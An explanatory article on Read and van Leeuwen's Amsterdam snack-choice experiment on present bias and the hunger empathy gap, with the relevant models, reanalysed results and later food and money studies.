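# Read and van Leeuwen's snack choice experiment on present bias

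## The two ideas the experiment tested

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes a field experiment on how people's choices change between the day they plan something and the day they get it. The researchers asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for the following week, then returned a week later and, without warning, let them choose again. About half chose an unhealthy snack in advance (a Mars bar, a Snickers bar, crisps or coated nuts, rather than an apple or a banana), and 83% took one on the day. People who were hungry when they chose in advance were also more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, whether or not they would be hungry when they got it.

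Dynamic inconsistency is a systematic change in what a person prefers for a given date as that date approaches. The experiment tested for it by comparing participants' advance choices with their immediate choices, which shifted towards unhealthy snacks. The second idea, the empathy gap, is a failure to allow fully for how one will feel in a different bodily or emotional state, and the experiment tested for it through the effect of hunger on the advance choice. By 1998 economists had been writing about dynamic inconsistency for four decades, but the psychologist and economist George Loewenstein had set out the general thinking behind the empathy gap only two years earlier.

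### Dynamic inconsistency

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist R. H. Strotz first asked whether a person who chooses the consumption plan that looks best today would keep to it if free to reconsider later. He assumed that all the person's expectations about future desires and means come true, so mistaken expectations could not explain a change of plan. He concluded that the person will generally drop the plan anyway.

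Whether people keep to a plan depends on how they weight the future. Strotz used the example of champagne on September 26 to distinguish weight that depends on the date itself from weight that depends on how far away it is. If that day is his birthday, he may give it special weight, which stays the same as the year goes by. If he gives it little weight because it is far off, the weight will probably rise as the day approaches. Only weights that depend on how far away a date is can make someone change a plan, and some of those don't.

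Discounting means giving later utility (the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for someone) less weight than present utility. Under a constant discount rate, each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, so utility t days away is weighted by δ to the power t. Suppose two snacks arrive on the same day. Each has a stream of effects that starts that day and has some total value to the person eating it. Delaying both snacks by seven days multiplies both totals by δ to the power seven, so the person still prefers the same snack.

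Strotz gave the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to split spending between 1957 and 1958. If the two years have the same relative importance to that person in 1956 as they will in 1957, the person will confirm the plan when 1957 comes. Strotz called this the harmony case, and proved that when the weight given to a year depends on how far away it is, only a constant discount rate guarantees harmony. He saw no reason why people should naturally discount at a constant rate. He guessed that most of us start out overvaluing whatever is close, and learn from parents and social pressure to plan as if we did not.

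The formula that economists now use for this overvaluing began as a model of something else. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote it down to describe how a generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. In 1997 David Laibson applied it within one life, with a person's later selves in place of later generations. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give it in this form:

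$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

Here u is the utility felt in each period and δ is the ordinary discount factor. The new term β, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, multiplies the utility of every period after the present. When β equals 1, the formula becomes constant discounting. When β is below 1, the person has present bias, meaning they give extra weight to what they feel now compared with everything later. Economists call the formula quasi-hyperbolic because it roughly imitates the hyperbolic curves, steep at first and then much flatter, that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. The discount rate is 1 − βδ for the step from now to the next period and only 1 − δ for each step after that. According to Ericson and Laibson, typical estimates of β are well below 1 and those of δ are close to 1, so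 most of the impatience is in the first step.

Present bias can reverse a choice between two snacks handed over at the same moment only if the snacks spread their effects over time in different ways. If the whole effect of each snack fell in that single instant, both would get the same weight. To describe the difference in timing, Read and van Leeuwen borrowed a distinction from Klaus Wertenbroch. Of two goods, the virtue is the one that gives less utility in the short term and more in the long run, and the vice is the other one. The terms are relative, so a cigarette is a vice relative to a stick of gum. Crisps are a vice relative to an apple because the salt and fat please at once, while the spoiled dinner comes later and the heart disease much later.

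Read and van Leeuwen's example sets β at 0.5 and δ at 1, so present bias is the only source of discounting. The virtue yields 25 in the period when the person receives it and 200 in the next. The vice yields 100 in each of those periods.

| | Utility stream | Value when chosen on the day | Value when chosen one period ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 25, then 200 | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 |
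| Vice | 100, then 100 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

On the day, the person prefers the vice, valuing it at 150 and the virtue at 125. One period earlier, the person prefers the virtue, valuing it at 112.5 and the vice at 100. The utilities are the same at both times, and the person learns nothing in between. The preference changes because β applies to different parts of the utility. In advance, it multiplies all the utility from both goods, so the person ranks them as someone without present bias would (225 for the virtue and 200 for the vice). On the day, β reduces most of the virtue's utility but not the first 100 from the vice.

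In the same example, the virtue is better by 100 later and worse by 75 now, so a person chooses it on the day only if β is above 0.75. Someone with a present bias that mild plans to eat the apple and then eats it. The theory therefore doesn't require everybody to switch, but it does imply that most switches should be from virtue to vice. Read and van Leeuwen accordingly predicted that every group, hungry or not, would choose more unhealthy snacks at immediate choice than at advance choice.

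Ericson and Laibson distinguish inconsistent choices, which an experimenter can observe, from inconsistent preferences, which are one possible explanation for them. Models of temptation can produce the same switches from consistent preferences, so a switch alone doesn't show that a person's preferences are inconsistent.

### The empathy gap

The β formula does not include hunger, which is central to Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996). Loewenstein grouped hunger with thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug craving as "visceral factors". They all feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and change how much a person wants particular things. Loewenstein distinguished them from tastes, such as a liking for barbecued chicken, which depend on stored memory and change slowly. Hunger comes and goes within hours, follows circumstances fairly predictably, and leaves no lasting change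 in the person.

Loewenstein proposed that people make two errors about visceral states such as hunger. They underestimate how strongly a future state will move them, and they let their current state influence decisions about a time when it will have passed. The standard example of the second error is buying too much food when shopping on an empty stomach. Loewenstein thought this was "probably a minor effect" compared with the others on his list, but it is the one that the Amsterdam results address when they show the effect of present hunger on advance choice.

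People can make this error in either direction. A cold-to-hot empathy gap occurs when a satisfied person chooses for their future hungry self, as when someone says after a huge dinner that they will skip breakfast. A hot-to-cold gap is the reverse, as when a hungry diner orders more than they can finish. Read and van Leeuwen suspected that hot-to-cold gaps are rarer in daily life, since people spend little time in hot states and seldom plan ahead while in one.

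Loewenstein offered this partly as a rival to discounting. He asked why people who simply overvalue what is immediate would lose control over food, sex and drugs so much more than over other things, and why venting baking smells into a shopping mall would help a cookie shop when the smell doesn't bring the cookie any closer in time. His most striking evidence was a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked expectant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority preferred to do without, but most of them changed their minds after labour began and the pain arrived, including women who had given birth before. Nobody changed her mind earlier. A hyperbolic curve steepens gradually as a date approaches, so Loewenstein argued that it should have produced at least some reversals before labour. That seems a fair objection to a smooth curve, but it has less force against the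 β formula, in which the extra weight arrives all at once when the future becomes the present.

Loewenstein, Drazen Prelec and Shatto ran a controlled test using curiosity, which a short quiz can arouse. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, a working paper by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), describes the procedure. Participants saw five sample geography questions with their answers, so they knew what kind of questions to expect. They were then given five new questions to attempt, and could have either the answers to those or a chocolate bar. Half chose before trying the questions and half chose afterwards. Those who chose beforehand were significantly more likely to take the chocolate, as if they did not foresee how much they would soon want the answers.

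That result alone doesn't show that people underestimate their curiosity, since a person might foresee it and still prefer the chocolate. A follow-up study helps to rule out this explanation. Participants predicted which reward they would want after trying the quiz, and they underestimated how often they would choose the answers.

Read and van Leeuwen had a different objection to the curiosity study, which concerned how much people allow for their future state. The study compares people who are not yet curious with people who already are, both choosing for a future in which they will be curious. A difference between the groups' choices shows that people allow too little for their future state, but not whether they allow for it at all. Testing that requires people who are in the same state now but are choosing for different future states, such as hungry people choosing for an afternoon when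 they will be hungry and equally hungry people choosing for the hour after lunch. The Amsterdam experiment included both comparisons.

In the 2003 journal version of their paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin turned the empathy gap into an economic model, which they called projection bias. People get the direction of a change in taste right, on this account, and underestimate how far it will go. The prediction lands somewhere between the tastes they will have and the tastes they have now:

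$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

The left side is the utility a person now in state s′ expects from consuming c later, in state s. The number α runs from 0, where the forecast is correct, to 1, where the person assumes future tastes will be the same as present ones.

Some invented numbers show how this can lead people to change their minds. Suppose a Mars bar is worth 10 to a hungry person and 4 to a satisfied one, an apple is worth 6 to both, and α is 0.5. A hungry person choosing a snack for the hour after lunch expects the Mars bar to be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so they order it. After lunch it is worth only 4, and they prefer the apple. This switch from unhealthy to healthy is the opposite of what present bias produces. If α is above two-thirds, a satisfied person choosing for a hungry afternoon will pick the apple in advance but prefer the Mars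 bar when the time comes.

The model is deliberately simplified to have one α for every kind of state. This implies that a person is equally bad at imagining thirst and cocaine addiction, and equally bad at forecasting from hot to cold and from cold to hot. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that this is too restrictive for a general definition. Read and van Leeuwen had treated the relative size of the hot-to-cold and cold-to-hot gaps as an open question, and their design could measure both.

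### Foreseeing a change of mind

Strotz opened his paper with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Ulysses predicts perfectly what the Sirens' song will do to him, but his preferences are still inconsistent, because what he wants now for that hour is not what he will want when it comes. Since he predicts his later preferences correctly, Read and van Leeuwen denied that his case is an empathy gap. Ulysses responds with commitment, which means giving up the chance to change one's mind later. Strotz noticed a milder form of commitment in his own choice to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant forgoing the interest.

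People with present bias differ in how well they foresee it. Ericson and Laibson call people sophisticated if they correctly foresee their own future β, and fully naive if they expect it to be 1 and so see no reason to commit themselves in advance. Naive people and people with an empathy gap both make forecasting errors, but naive people misjudge how much weight they will give the present when it arrives, while people with an empathy gap misjudge how appealing the thing itself will be.

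Projection bias does not leave room in the same way for someone like Ulysses, who foresees that he will abandon his plan and binds himself to it. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, a person's true preferences are consistent over time, and plans change only because the person wrongly forecast their future tastes. Someone fully aware of this error would correct the forecast and have no change of plan to foresee. The model does allow for partial awareness, as when people know that they overshop when hungry but still do it.

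This difference let Read and van Leeuwen test the two ideas separately. They measured the empathy gap by comparing the advance choices of people who were as hungry as they would be when they ate the snack with those of people who were more or less hungry. They measured dynamic inconsistency by comparing advance choices with immediate ones. The most useful participants for this purpose were those whose hunger was the same both times. When s equals s′, α drops out of the formula, and a hungry person choosing for a time next week when they will be equally hungry can rely on their current appetite. If such people still switch to the Mars bar on the day, misjudged hunger can't be the reason. Read and van Leeuwen likened them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette while feeling the same craving they expect to resist tomorrow.

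## The Amsterdam field experiment

### How the snack offer worked

The participants worked in banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and the University of Amsterdam. Read and van Leeuwen wanted people who worked a full day and would be in the same place a week later. They also wanted to hide that they were running an experiment, so they asked for no personal details and guessed that everyone was between 20 and 40. Of the 200 people in the results, 116 were women.

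To pick the snacks, the researchers gave 18 people a list of five kinds of fruit, five chocolate bars and three salty snacks. They judged apples and bananas the healthiest, and Mars and Snickers the least healthy of the chocolate bars. Many thought the other healthy snacks were inconvenient to eat at work (oranges were "too messy"), so only two fruits made the final six. The other four were the two chocolate bars, paprika crisps and coated nuts (borrelnoten). Another 18 people, from the same population as the participants, then ranked the six by healthiness, and all of them put the apple and the banana in the top two places. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the researchers never described the snacks to the participants as healthy or unhealthy.

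On the first visit, the researchers said they were giving away free snacks at workplaces and would bring them in a week. They showed each person the six snacks, gave the day and time they would return, and asked which snack the person would want then. They made each visit either just after lunch, when most people would be satisfied (S), or at about 4:30 to 5:00 in the afternoon, when most would be hungry (H). This produced four groups, HH, HS, SH and SS, where the first letter gives a person's state at the advance choice and the second their state at the immediate choice. Someone in the SH group, for example, made the advance choice just after lunch, for a snack that would arrive late in the afternoon.

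A week later the researchers came back at the promised time and asked each person to choose a snack to have right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. When some people asked whether the researchers knew what they had chosen before, the researchers said no and showed them a list of names only as proof. The researchers must have recorded the choices somewhere else, since they later matched each person's two answers.

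Read and van Leeuwen used a revision design, in which a person makes a choice in advance and later gets to choose again. Participants did not know they would choose again, so as far as they knew the first choice was final. Ericson and Laibson call a switch under these conditions a "strong form" preference reversal, because the same person makes the same decision twice. In many other studies, different people choose for now and for later, so a difference between the groups could look like a change of mind.

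The researchers wanted 50 people in each group and expected to lose some, so they recruited 60 per group, or 240 in all. In the second week they looked for everyone, but tried less hard once they had found 50 in a group at the right time. They found all but 14. Another 26 got a snack too late to count, sometimes on the wrong day or at the wrong time. People who are easy to find at their desks may differ a little from people who aren't, but the losses look too small to affect the main result.

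### From fruit to Mars bars

In every group, more people took an unhealthy snack on the day than had chosen one in advance.

| Group | Advance choice | Immediate choice | Unhealthy in advance | Unhealthy on the day | Switched from healthy to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | late afternoon | late afternoon | 78% | 92% | 9 of 11 | 2 of 39 |
| SH | after lunch | late afternoon | 56% | 88% | 18 of 22 | 2 of 28 |
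| HS | late afternoon | after lunch | 42% | 82% | 20 of 29 | 0 of 21 |
| SS | after lunch | after lunch | 26% | 70% | 23 of 37 | 1 of 13 |
| All | | | 51% | 83% | 70 of 99 | 5 of 101 |

The counts of switches are recalculated because the published figures don't quite agree. The paper's table of switches implies that 44% of the HS group chose an unhealthy snack in advance. But in the text, HS is 36 points below HH, which implies 42%, the figure Loewenstein and colleagues also print. The table's subgroup counts for SH and HS are also each off by one. If 11, 22, 29 and 37 people chose a healthy snack in advance in HH, SH, HS and SS respectively, the results match all the published switching percentages, the 36-point gap and the t values for the four groups. They are close to the published statistics for hunger but don't match them exactly. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusions.

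Of the 99 people who had planned to have fruit, 70 took something else. Only 5 of the 101 who had planned on an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. A McNemar test leaves out everyone who stuck to the same kind of snack and compares the number of switches in each direction, which should be about equal if the change of date makes no difference. The test statistic is about 56, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

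The switches in HH and SS can't be due to misjudged hunger. The share of unhealthy snacks rose by 44 points in SS. It rose by only 14 points in HH, but 78% of that group had already planned on an unhealthy snack, so there was little room for a bigger increase. Nine of the 11 HH participants who had planned on fruit gave it up. Read and van Leeuwen found a significant increase in each of the four groups, though the evidence from HH was the weakest.

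In HS, where people first chose while hungry and chose again after lunch, an empathy gap alone would have led some of them to switch from a Mars bar to an apple. None did, and 20 switched the other way. Whatever moved people towards unhealthy snacks on the day outweighed any effect of no longer being hungry.

The procedure may have produced some of the switching. Everyone made the advance choice first, and no group chose only on the day, so the effect of the date can't be separated from any effect of answering the same question twice. Many people felt that they should take the snack they had originally chosen, and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything they liked and stressed that there was plenty of each snack. Some people could have heard this as encouragement to switch. That may well have raised the number of switches, but it doesn't obviously explain why almost all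 of them were from healthy to unhealthy snacks, since people who had planned on a Mars bar were also told they could have any snack and hardly any of them asked for an apple. The reminder could still have worked as permission to indulge, and a group that didn't hear it would have helped to settle this.

### The effect of hunger

The test for an empathy gap uses only the advance choices. Among people due to get their snack late in the afternoon, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. Among people due to get it after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. On average, being hungry when choosing raised unhealthy choices by about 19 percentage points, although that hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived.

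Expected hunger raised the share of unhealthy snacks chosen by about 33 percentage points. People took into account how hungry they would be the following week, but their current hunger also influenced their choices. Both effects were statistically significant, and there was no sign of an interaction, so each was about the same size regardless of the other state.

Read and van Leeuwen compared the hot-to-cold and cold-to-hot empathy gaps by looking at people in the same present state who were choosing for different future states. They found differences of 36 points for hungry people and 30 for satisfied people, and concluded that the two gaps were about equal. Calling these differences empathy gaps is confusing, because a larger difference means that people allowed more for their future state. The errors are measured by comparing people in different present states who were choosing for the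 same future state. By that measure, the hot-to-cold error was 16 points (HS against SS) and the cold-to-hot error was 22 (HH against SH). With 50 people in a group, the six-point difference between the errors is too small to mean much, so the conclusion that the two gaps are about equal still holds.

These figures can also roughly illustrate α, the strength of the error in the projection bias model. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the advance choices in HH and SS, where present and future states match, as true preferences, and these differ by 52 percentage points. If the percentages changed linearly with the forecasts, present hunger would account for 19 of those points, and α would be about 19/52 = 0.37.

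This is not a proper estimate, because α applies to how much a person expects to enjoy a snack, not to the percentage of people who choose it. It is also imprecise. Expected hunger had a larger effect than present hunger, but Read and van Leeuwen found that the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with an α of 0.5, at which both would count equally.

The 52 points are also hard to treat as the effect of hunger on people's tastes. On the day, 90% of hungry people and 76% of satisfied people took an unhealthy snack, a difference of only 14 points. Expected hunger thus changed people's plans by more than twice as many points as actual hunger changed what they took, which looks odd if people underestimate how much hunger will matter. The most likely reason is that so many people wanted an unhealthy snack on the day, hungry or not, that hunger could not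 raise the share much further. Still, the gap makes the advance choices in HH and SS an unreliable guide to what people really like when hungry or satisfied.

The researchers never measured hunger, so all these comparisons use the time of day in its place. Their evidence that the timing had worked was that people took more unhealthy snacks late in the afternoon than after lunch. But people might also do this because they are tired near the end of a working day, or out of habit. If so, the experiment would still show that people's present circumstances affect what they order for next week, but hunger would not be the cause.

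The hunger results also depend on the four groups having been similar to begin with. Read and van Leeuwen say that they varied the time of day, but not whether they assigned people to the groups at random or how they spread the groups across workplaces. If much of one group came from the hospital and much of another from the banks, a difference in taste between nurses and bank clerks could be mistaken for an effect of hunger. This problem does not affect the switch to unhealthy snacks, because that result compares each person's two choices.

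### Who switched, and whether plans mattered

Read and van Leeuwen expected women to switch more than men. They based this on a 1997 study by Grogan, Bell and Conner, in which women were more likely than men to see sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy, although both sexes intended to eat them about equally often. The results matched the prediction. According to Collins's online chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies*, 48% of men and 51% of women chose a healthy snack in advance, but only 25% of men and 11% of women took one on the day.

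The difference was significant for choices made on the day but not for those made in advance. The explanation is less certain than the result, because nobody asked the participants how they saw the snacks, and two of the four unhealthy snacks were salty.

The researchers also noticed a pattern they had not predicted. If people had decided on the day purely by how hungry they were, HH should have ended up with the same share of unhealthy snacks as SH, and HS with the same share as SS. Instead, the four groups ranked in the same order on the day as they had in their advance choices. In the two groups that were hungry on the day, HH and SH, 82% of those who had planned on fruit abandoned it, but twice as many people in SH had planned on it, so slightly more of them ended up eating it.

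Read and van Leeuwen suggested that people anchor their final choice on their plan. If so, it is worth planning to have a salad at McDonald's, even though you will very probably order the hamburger.

The experiment provides only thin evidence for this idea. On the day, the number of people who took an unhealthy snack differed by two between HH and SH, and by six between HS and SS. Across all four groups, 87 of the 100 people who had been hungry at the advance choice took an unhealthy snack, compared with 79 of the 100 who had been satisfied. By a simple recalculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. Some people felt that they ought to stick to their original snack, which lends the idea some support, although they may just have been polite to strangers who were giving them food.

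### The fruit-or-chocolate version

Many people know a simpler version of the experiment, in which participants choose fruit for next week and chocolate for today. Laibson's (2010) conference slides, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, cite Read and van Leeuwen for two figures, "74% choose fruit" for next week and "70% choose chocolate" for today. Both figures come from the SS group alone, a quarter of the sample.

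Using that group (SS) is reasonable, since its members had just had lunch both times and most had planned on fruit, which left plenty of room for a switch. But it also showed the largest change, 44 points compared with about 32 for the whole sample, and the slides don't mention the other groups. The 200 participants split almost exactly in half between healthy and unhealthy snacks at the advance choice, and 78% of those who were hungry and expected to be hungry again (HH) planned on an unhealthy one. Leaving out the other groups therefore makes it look as if people generally plan to eat better than they do. Ericson and Laibson's later account gives the pooled figures along with those for both HH and SS.

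Describing the 70% as people who took chocolate is also wrong, because that figure includes everyone who took crisps or coated nuts. Read and van Leeuwen did not report sweet and salty snacks separately, so their paper doesn't show how many people took chocolate.

The details became vaguer as the story spread. In Harvard Magazine's *The Marketplace of Perceptions* (2006), Laibson described the fruit-or-chocolate choice as what happens if you ask people, without naming a study. Harvard Gazette's *Of two minds* (2010), a report on one of his lectures, still mentioned the Dutch workers, who choose healthy snacks a week ahead and then chocolate on the day. In 2013 an American newspaper, The Columbian, attributed the experiment to Laibson and reported that people offered the food on the same day "invariably chose the chocolate", although 34 of the 200 in Amsterdam took fruit.

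## Later experiments on delay and on hunger

Nobody appears to have repeated the Amsterdam experiment exactly, with all four combinations of hunger. Later researchers have mostly studied delay and hunger separately. One delay experiment, with German schoolchildren, followed the original procedure fairly closely, while others had people choose baskets of groceries, canteen meals or money. Very few hunger experiments asked people to choose for a later time when their appetite might be different.

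### Apples and Smarties

Bucher-Koenen and Schmidt (2011), in *Time (In)Consistent Food Choice of Children and Teenagers*, offered an apple or a packet of Smarties to 244 pupils aged 6 to 18 at four German schools. Pupils left the classroom one at a time and told an experimenter which snack they wanted to receive the next day. On the second day, at about the same time of day, a different experimenter let them choose again and told them they didn't have to stick to their earlier answer.

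About 57% of the pupils asked for an apple in advance, and 50% took one on the day. Thirty-seven switched from the apple to Smarties, and about 20 switched the other way, judging by the percentages. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large only about 2% of the time. The shift was in the same direction as in Amsterdam but much smaller, at 7 percentage points instead of 32. About 27% of the pupils who had planned to have an apple switched, compared with 71% of the adults who had planned to have fruit.

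Bucher-Koenen and Schmidt think their pupils were more consistent because hunger stayed roughly constant and there were only two foods. The first reason is not convincing, since the biggest shift in Amsterdam was in the SS group, who had just eaten lunch both times they chose. The second is more plausible, because a pupil who felt like crisps couldn't have them. The pupils also had to wait up to 20 minutes for the whole class to finish before they could eat. If present bias favours only what people can have immediately, that wait would have weakened it.

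Only 28% of the youngest pupils planned on an apple, compared with 77% of the oldest. Among those who did, 38% of the 6- to 7-year-olds and 45% of the 8- to 9-year-olds switched to Smarties, compared with only 15% of those aged 14 and over. Overall, the youngest children were fairly consistent, mostly because they wanted Smarties on both days. Bucher-Koenen and Schmidt suggest that older pupils who stuck with the apple may have foreseen the temptation and had a way to deal with it. But a pupil with only a mild present bias would also have stuck with the apple, even without foreseeing the temptation. As in Amsterdam, female participants switched more often than male participants.

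### Groceries at the door

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran the largest field test of delay with food, reported in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. They worked with two grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, which invited customers to join a free home delivery programme. As in Amsterdam, nobody told the customers that they were in an experiment. Each of the 389 customers filled a $10 basket for delivery about a week later, choosing from 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks.

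At the door, the delivery person surprised customers by offering to exchange up to four items. In Chicago, the choices were four extra foods that the researchers had picked to suit the customers' tastes. In Los Angeles, customers could choose from all 20 foods.

| | Chicago | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 218 | 171 |
| Exchanged something at the first delivery | 38% | 39% |
| Average change in fruit and vegetable items | −0.22 | −0.17 |
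| Average change in calories | +62 | +58 |
| Later accepted commitment | 33% | 78% |
| Accepted, among those who had kept their first order | 40% | 90% |
| Accepted, among those who had changed it | 22% | 59% |

The average basket changed very little, losing about a fifth of an item of fruit or vegetables and gaining about 2% in calories. These averages include customers who changed nothing and those who exchanged one vegetable for another. Of the 474 deliveries for which customers had not yet had a chance to commit, 203 involved an exchange, and 112 changed the balance of fruit and vegetables to snacks. In 96 of those 112 (86%), the customer ended up with less fruit and vegetables. Far fewer people changed their minds than in Amsterdam, but the changes were almost as one-sided. In Amsterdam, 70 of the 75 people who switched between healthy and unhealthy snacks (93%) chose the unhealthy one.

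One likely reason is that the delivery person arrived with the basket already packed, so customers who did nothing kept their original order. Read and van Leeuwen's participants had to choose again. Groceries are also not very tempting in the moment. Los Angeles customers said they ate about 85% of the food within three days, which is quick for groceries, but a Mars bar can be eaten right away.

Sadoff and colleagues added Los Angeles partly to address a weakness in the Chicago study. In Chicago, all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so customers might have exchanged fruit because it looked worse than they had expected. In Los Angeles, most foods of both kinds were perishable, and the shift was almost as large.

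Before a later delivery, the researchers asked customers whether they wanted to be able to make exchanges again or to commit to their order. Committing was free, and across the two cities, 53% of customers did so at least once. Those who had kept their earlier order were more likely to commit, so the commitment mostly restricted people who would not have changed much anyway. The offer had no detectable effect on what customers finally received.

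Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Several earlier experiments had instead found that inconsistent people were slightly more willing to commit. A simpler explanation for the grocery result is that people who had liked making exchanges wanted to be able to make them again.

The wording may have affected how many people committed. In Chicago, the researchers asked by phone whether to bring extra items, and some customers may have said no to save the delivery person trouble, without realising that they were binding themselves. In Los Angeles, the researchers made the restriction clear and told customers that either answer was no trouble. A much larger share committed there, perhaps because the researchers asked straight after customers had placed their orders. Commitment was related to earlier consistency in both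 cities, so the wording probably doesn't explain that relationship.

### Lunch in a canteen

Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, used meals that people ate as soon as they got them. In each of three weekly sessions, 73 students at a Bavarian college ordered a lunch for that day and another for the following week from the canteen's full menu of about 25 dishes. A computer picked one of each student's orders for the day, and the student ate it straight after the session. The researchers collected the trays to check that the students had eaten the food.

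The meals students ordered on the day were no less healthy overall than the ones they had ordered a week earlier, but the share of fruit and vegetables fell from 39% to 34% in main dishes and rose from 26% to 37% in desserts. Danzer and Zeidler suggest that students kept a rough health budget for the whole meal and made up for a less healthy main dish with a healthier dessert. That is possible, but they concede that they can't identify the cause, and present bias gives no reason to expect healthier desserts on the day.

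This is the main result against a general shift towards unhealthy food, but the design differed from that of the Amsterdam experiment in ways that could have hidden such a shift. The students knew they were in a study and that they would choose again a week later, and each order for the second session had a one in four chance of being served. They had also agreed not to eat for two hours before each session, so they were probably hungry every time. In Amsterdam, the group that was hungry both times (HH) showed the smallest increase in unhealthy choices.

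About half the students (52%) accepted a commitment to their advance orders. Danzer and Zeidler report that those who refused chose less healthy main dishes on the day and didn't make up for it at dessert, while those who accepted did. They interpret this as consistent with the grocery study. But the groups had only 38 and 35 students, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the difference in dessert results between the groups could easily be due to chance.

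A looser test, *Exercise and the Timing of Snack Choice* (2018), compared people who chose a post-exercise snack before they exercised with people who chose it afterwards. Those who chose beforehand were about a third more likely to pick an apple, and less likely to pick a brownie or refuse both. Exercise affects appetite, so delay may not be the cause of the difference.

### Why money may be different

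Daniel Read later ran the same kind of test with money and found no present bias. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) asked 201 Americans to choose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly let the participants choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the smaller, sooner certificate and 20 switched to the larger, later one. In another experiment, with 128 people and sums of just over £20, there were 44 switches to the sooner payment and 42 to the later one.

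Danzer and Zeidler also had their canteen students divide money between earlier and later dates. They estimated β at 1.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1 and so shows no sign of present bias. Students whose food choices became less healthy on the day were no more likely than the others to be impatient with money.

One explanation is that β applies to when people benefit from something, and nobody benefits from money until they spend it. Someone with €50 in their wallet who is offered €20 today or €21 next week can wait for the €21 and still buy lunch today. If people can save or borrow, they should compare the two payments using the interest rate available elsewhere, however impatient they are. They then have no particular reason to change their minds as the first payment gets closer. Economists who use money to measure present bias therefore have to assume that people spend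 it as soon as they receive it.

Read and colleagues prefer another explanation, based on Loewenstein's visceral factors. They suggest that junk food arouses a desire that is strongest when people can eat it immediately, and that a gift certificate doesn't arouse a similar desire. But in the Amsterdam experiment, people saw the snacks on both visits, so seeing the food can't explain the switch by itself. The desire would have to depend on being able to eat the snack right away, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from present bias, at least in this experiment.

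Unlike studies that found people consistent about money, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, found present bias for both money and food. They studied 697 pupils with an average age of 16 at four schools in Guiyang, China. The pupils divided amounts of money, a healthy snack (such as almonds) and an unhealthy one (such as M&M's) between two dates four weeks apart. They chose once a week before the earlier date and again on the date itself. The second time, they allocated about 7 percentage points more of the money and about 4 points more of each snack to the earlier date. The estimates of β were 0.66 for money, 0.70 for healthy snacks and 0.72 for unhealthy ones. Pupils who were more present-biased about money also tended to be more so about food, with a correlation of about 0.6.

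The pupils came from relatively poor backgrounds, and may have had few savings and little chance to borrow. If they spent the money as soon as they got it, it would have worked much like food. The delay between getting food and eating it doesn't neatly explain the differences between the food experiments, though, because the canteen lunches didn't produce a bigger shift than the groceries, as they should have if it did.

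Pupils in the Guiyang experiment chose when to have a given snack, rather than choosing between fruit and chocolate as in the Amsterdam experiment. They were about as eager to bring forward almonds as M&M's, so present bias about food isn't confined to junk food.

### Hunger, appetite and patience

Experiments have tested whether hunger changes what people want to eat now, whether it makes them less patient, and whether it distorts what they choose for a time when they will be more or less hungry. Only the third kind of experiment tests the empathy gap, because a hungry person who wants cake now may still know that they won't want it after lunch.

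The evidence on what people want now is mixed. Otterbring, Folwarczny and Gasiorowska (2024), in *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices*, asked 461 students near a university cafeteria how hungry they were and gave them eight hypothetical choices, such as between fruit salad and chocolate cake. Hungrier students leaned slightly towards the indulgent foods, with a correlation of 0.10, so hunger accounted for about 1% of the variation in their answers. The link appeared only among the roughly 60% of students who were less concerned about eating healthily. The researchers did not control who was hungry, so some other difference between the students could explain the link.

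*Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* (2025) gives stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled whether people were hungry. They tested 70 people twice, once after a protein shake and once without it, and found that hunger strengthened the preference for tasty food over healthy food. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (2026) used a similar design, also with 70 people, to study choices about food, delayed rewards and other people. About half did the hungry session first and half the fed one, so practice should not distort the comparison. Neither experiment tests whether hungry people can predict what they will want when fed, or the reverse.

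On patience, Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people once after a ten-hour fast and once when they had eaten within the past two hours. The participants chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, all of them hypothetical. The researchers fitted their answers to a hyperbolic curve:

$$V = \frac{R}{1 + kD}$$

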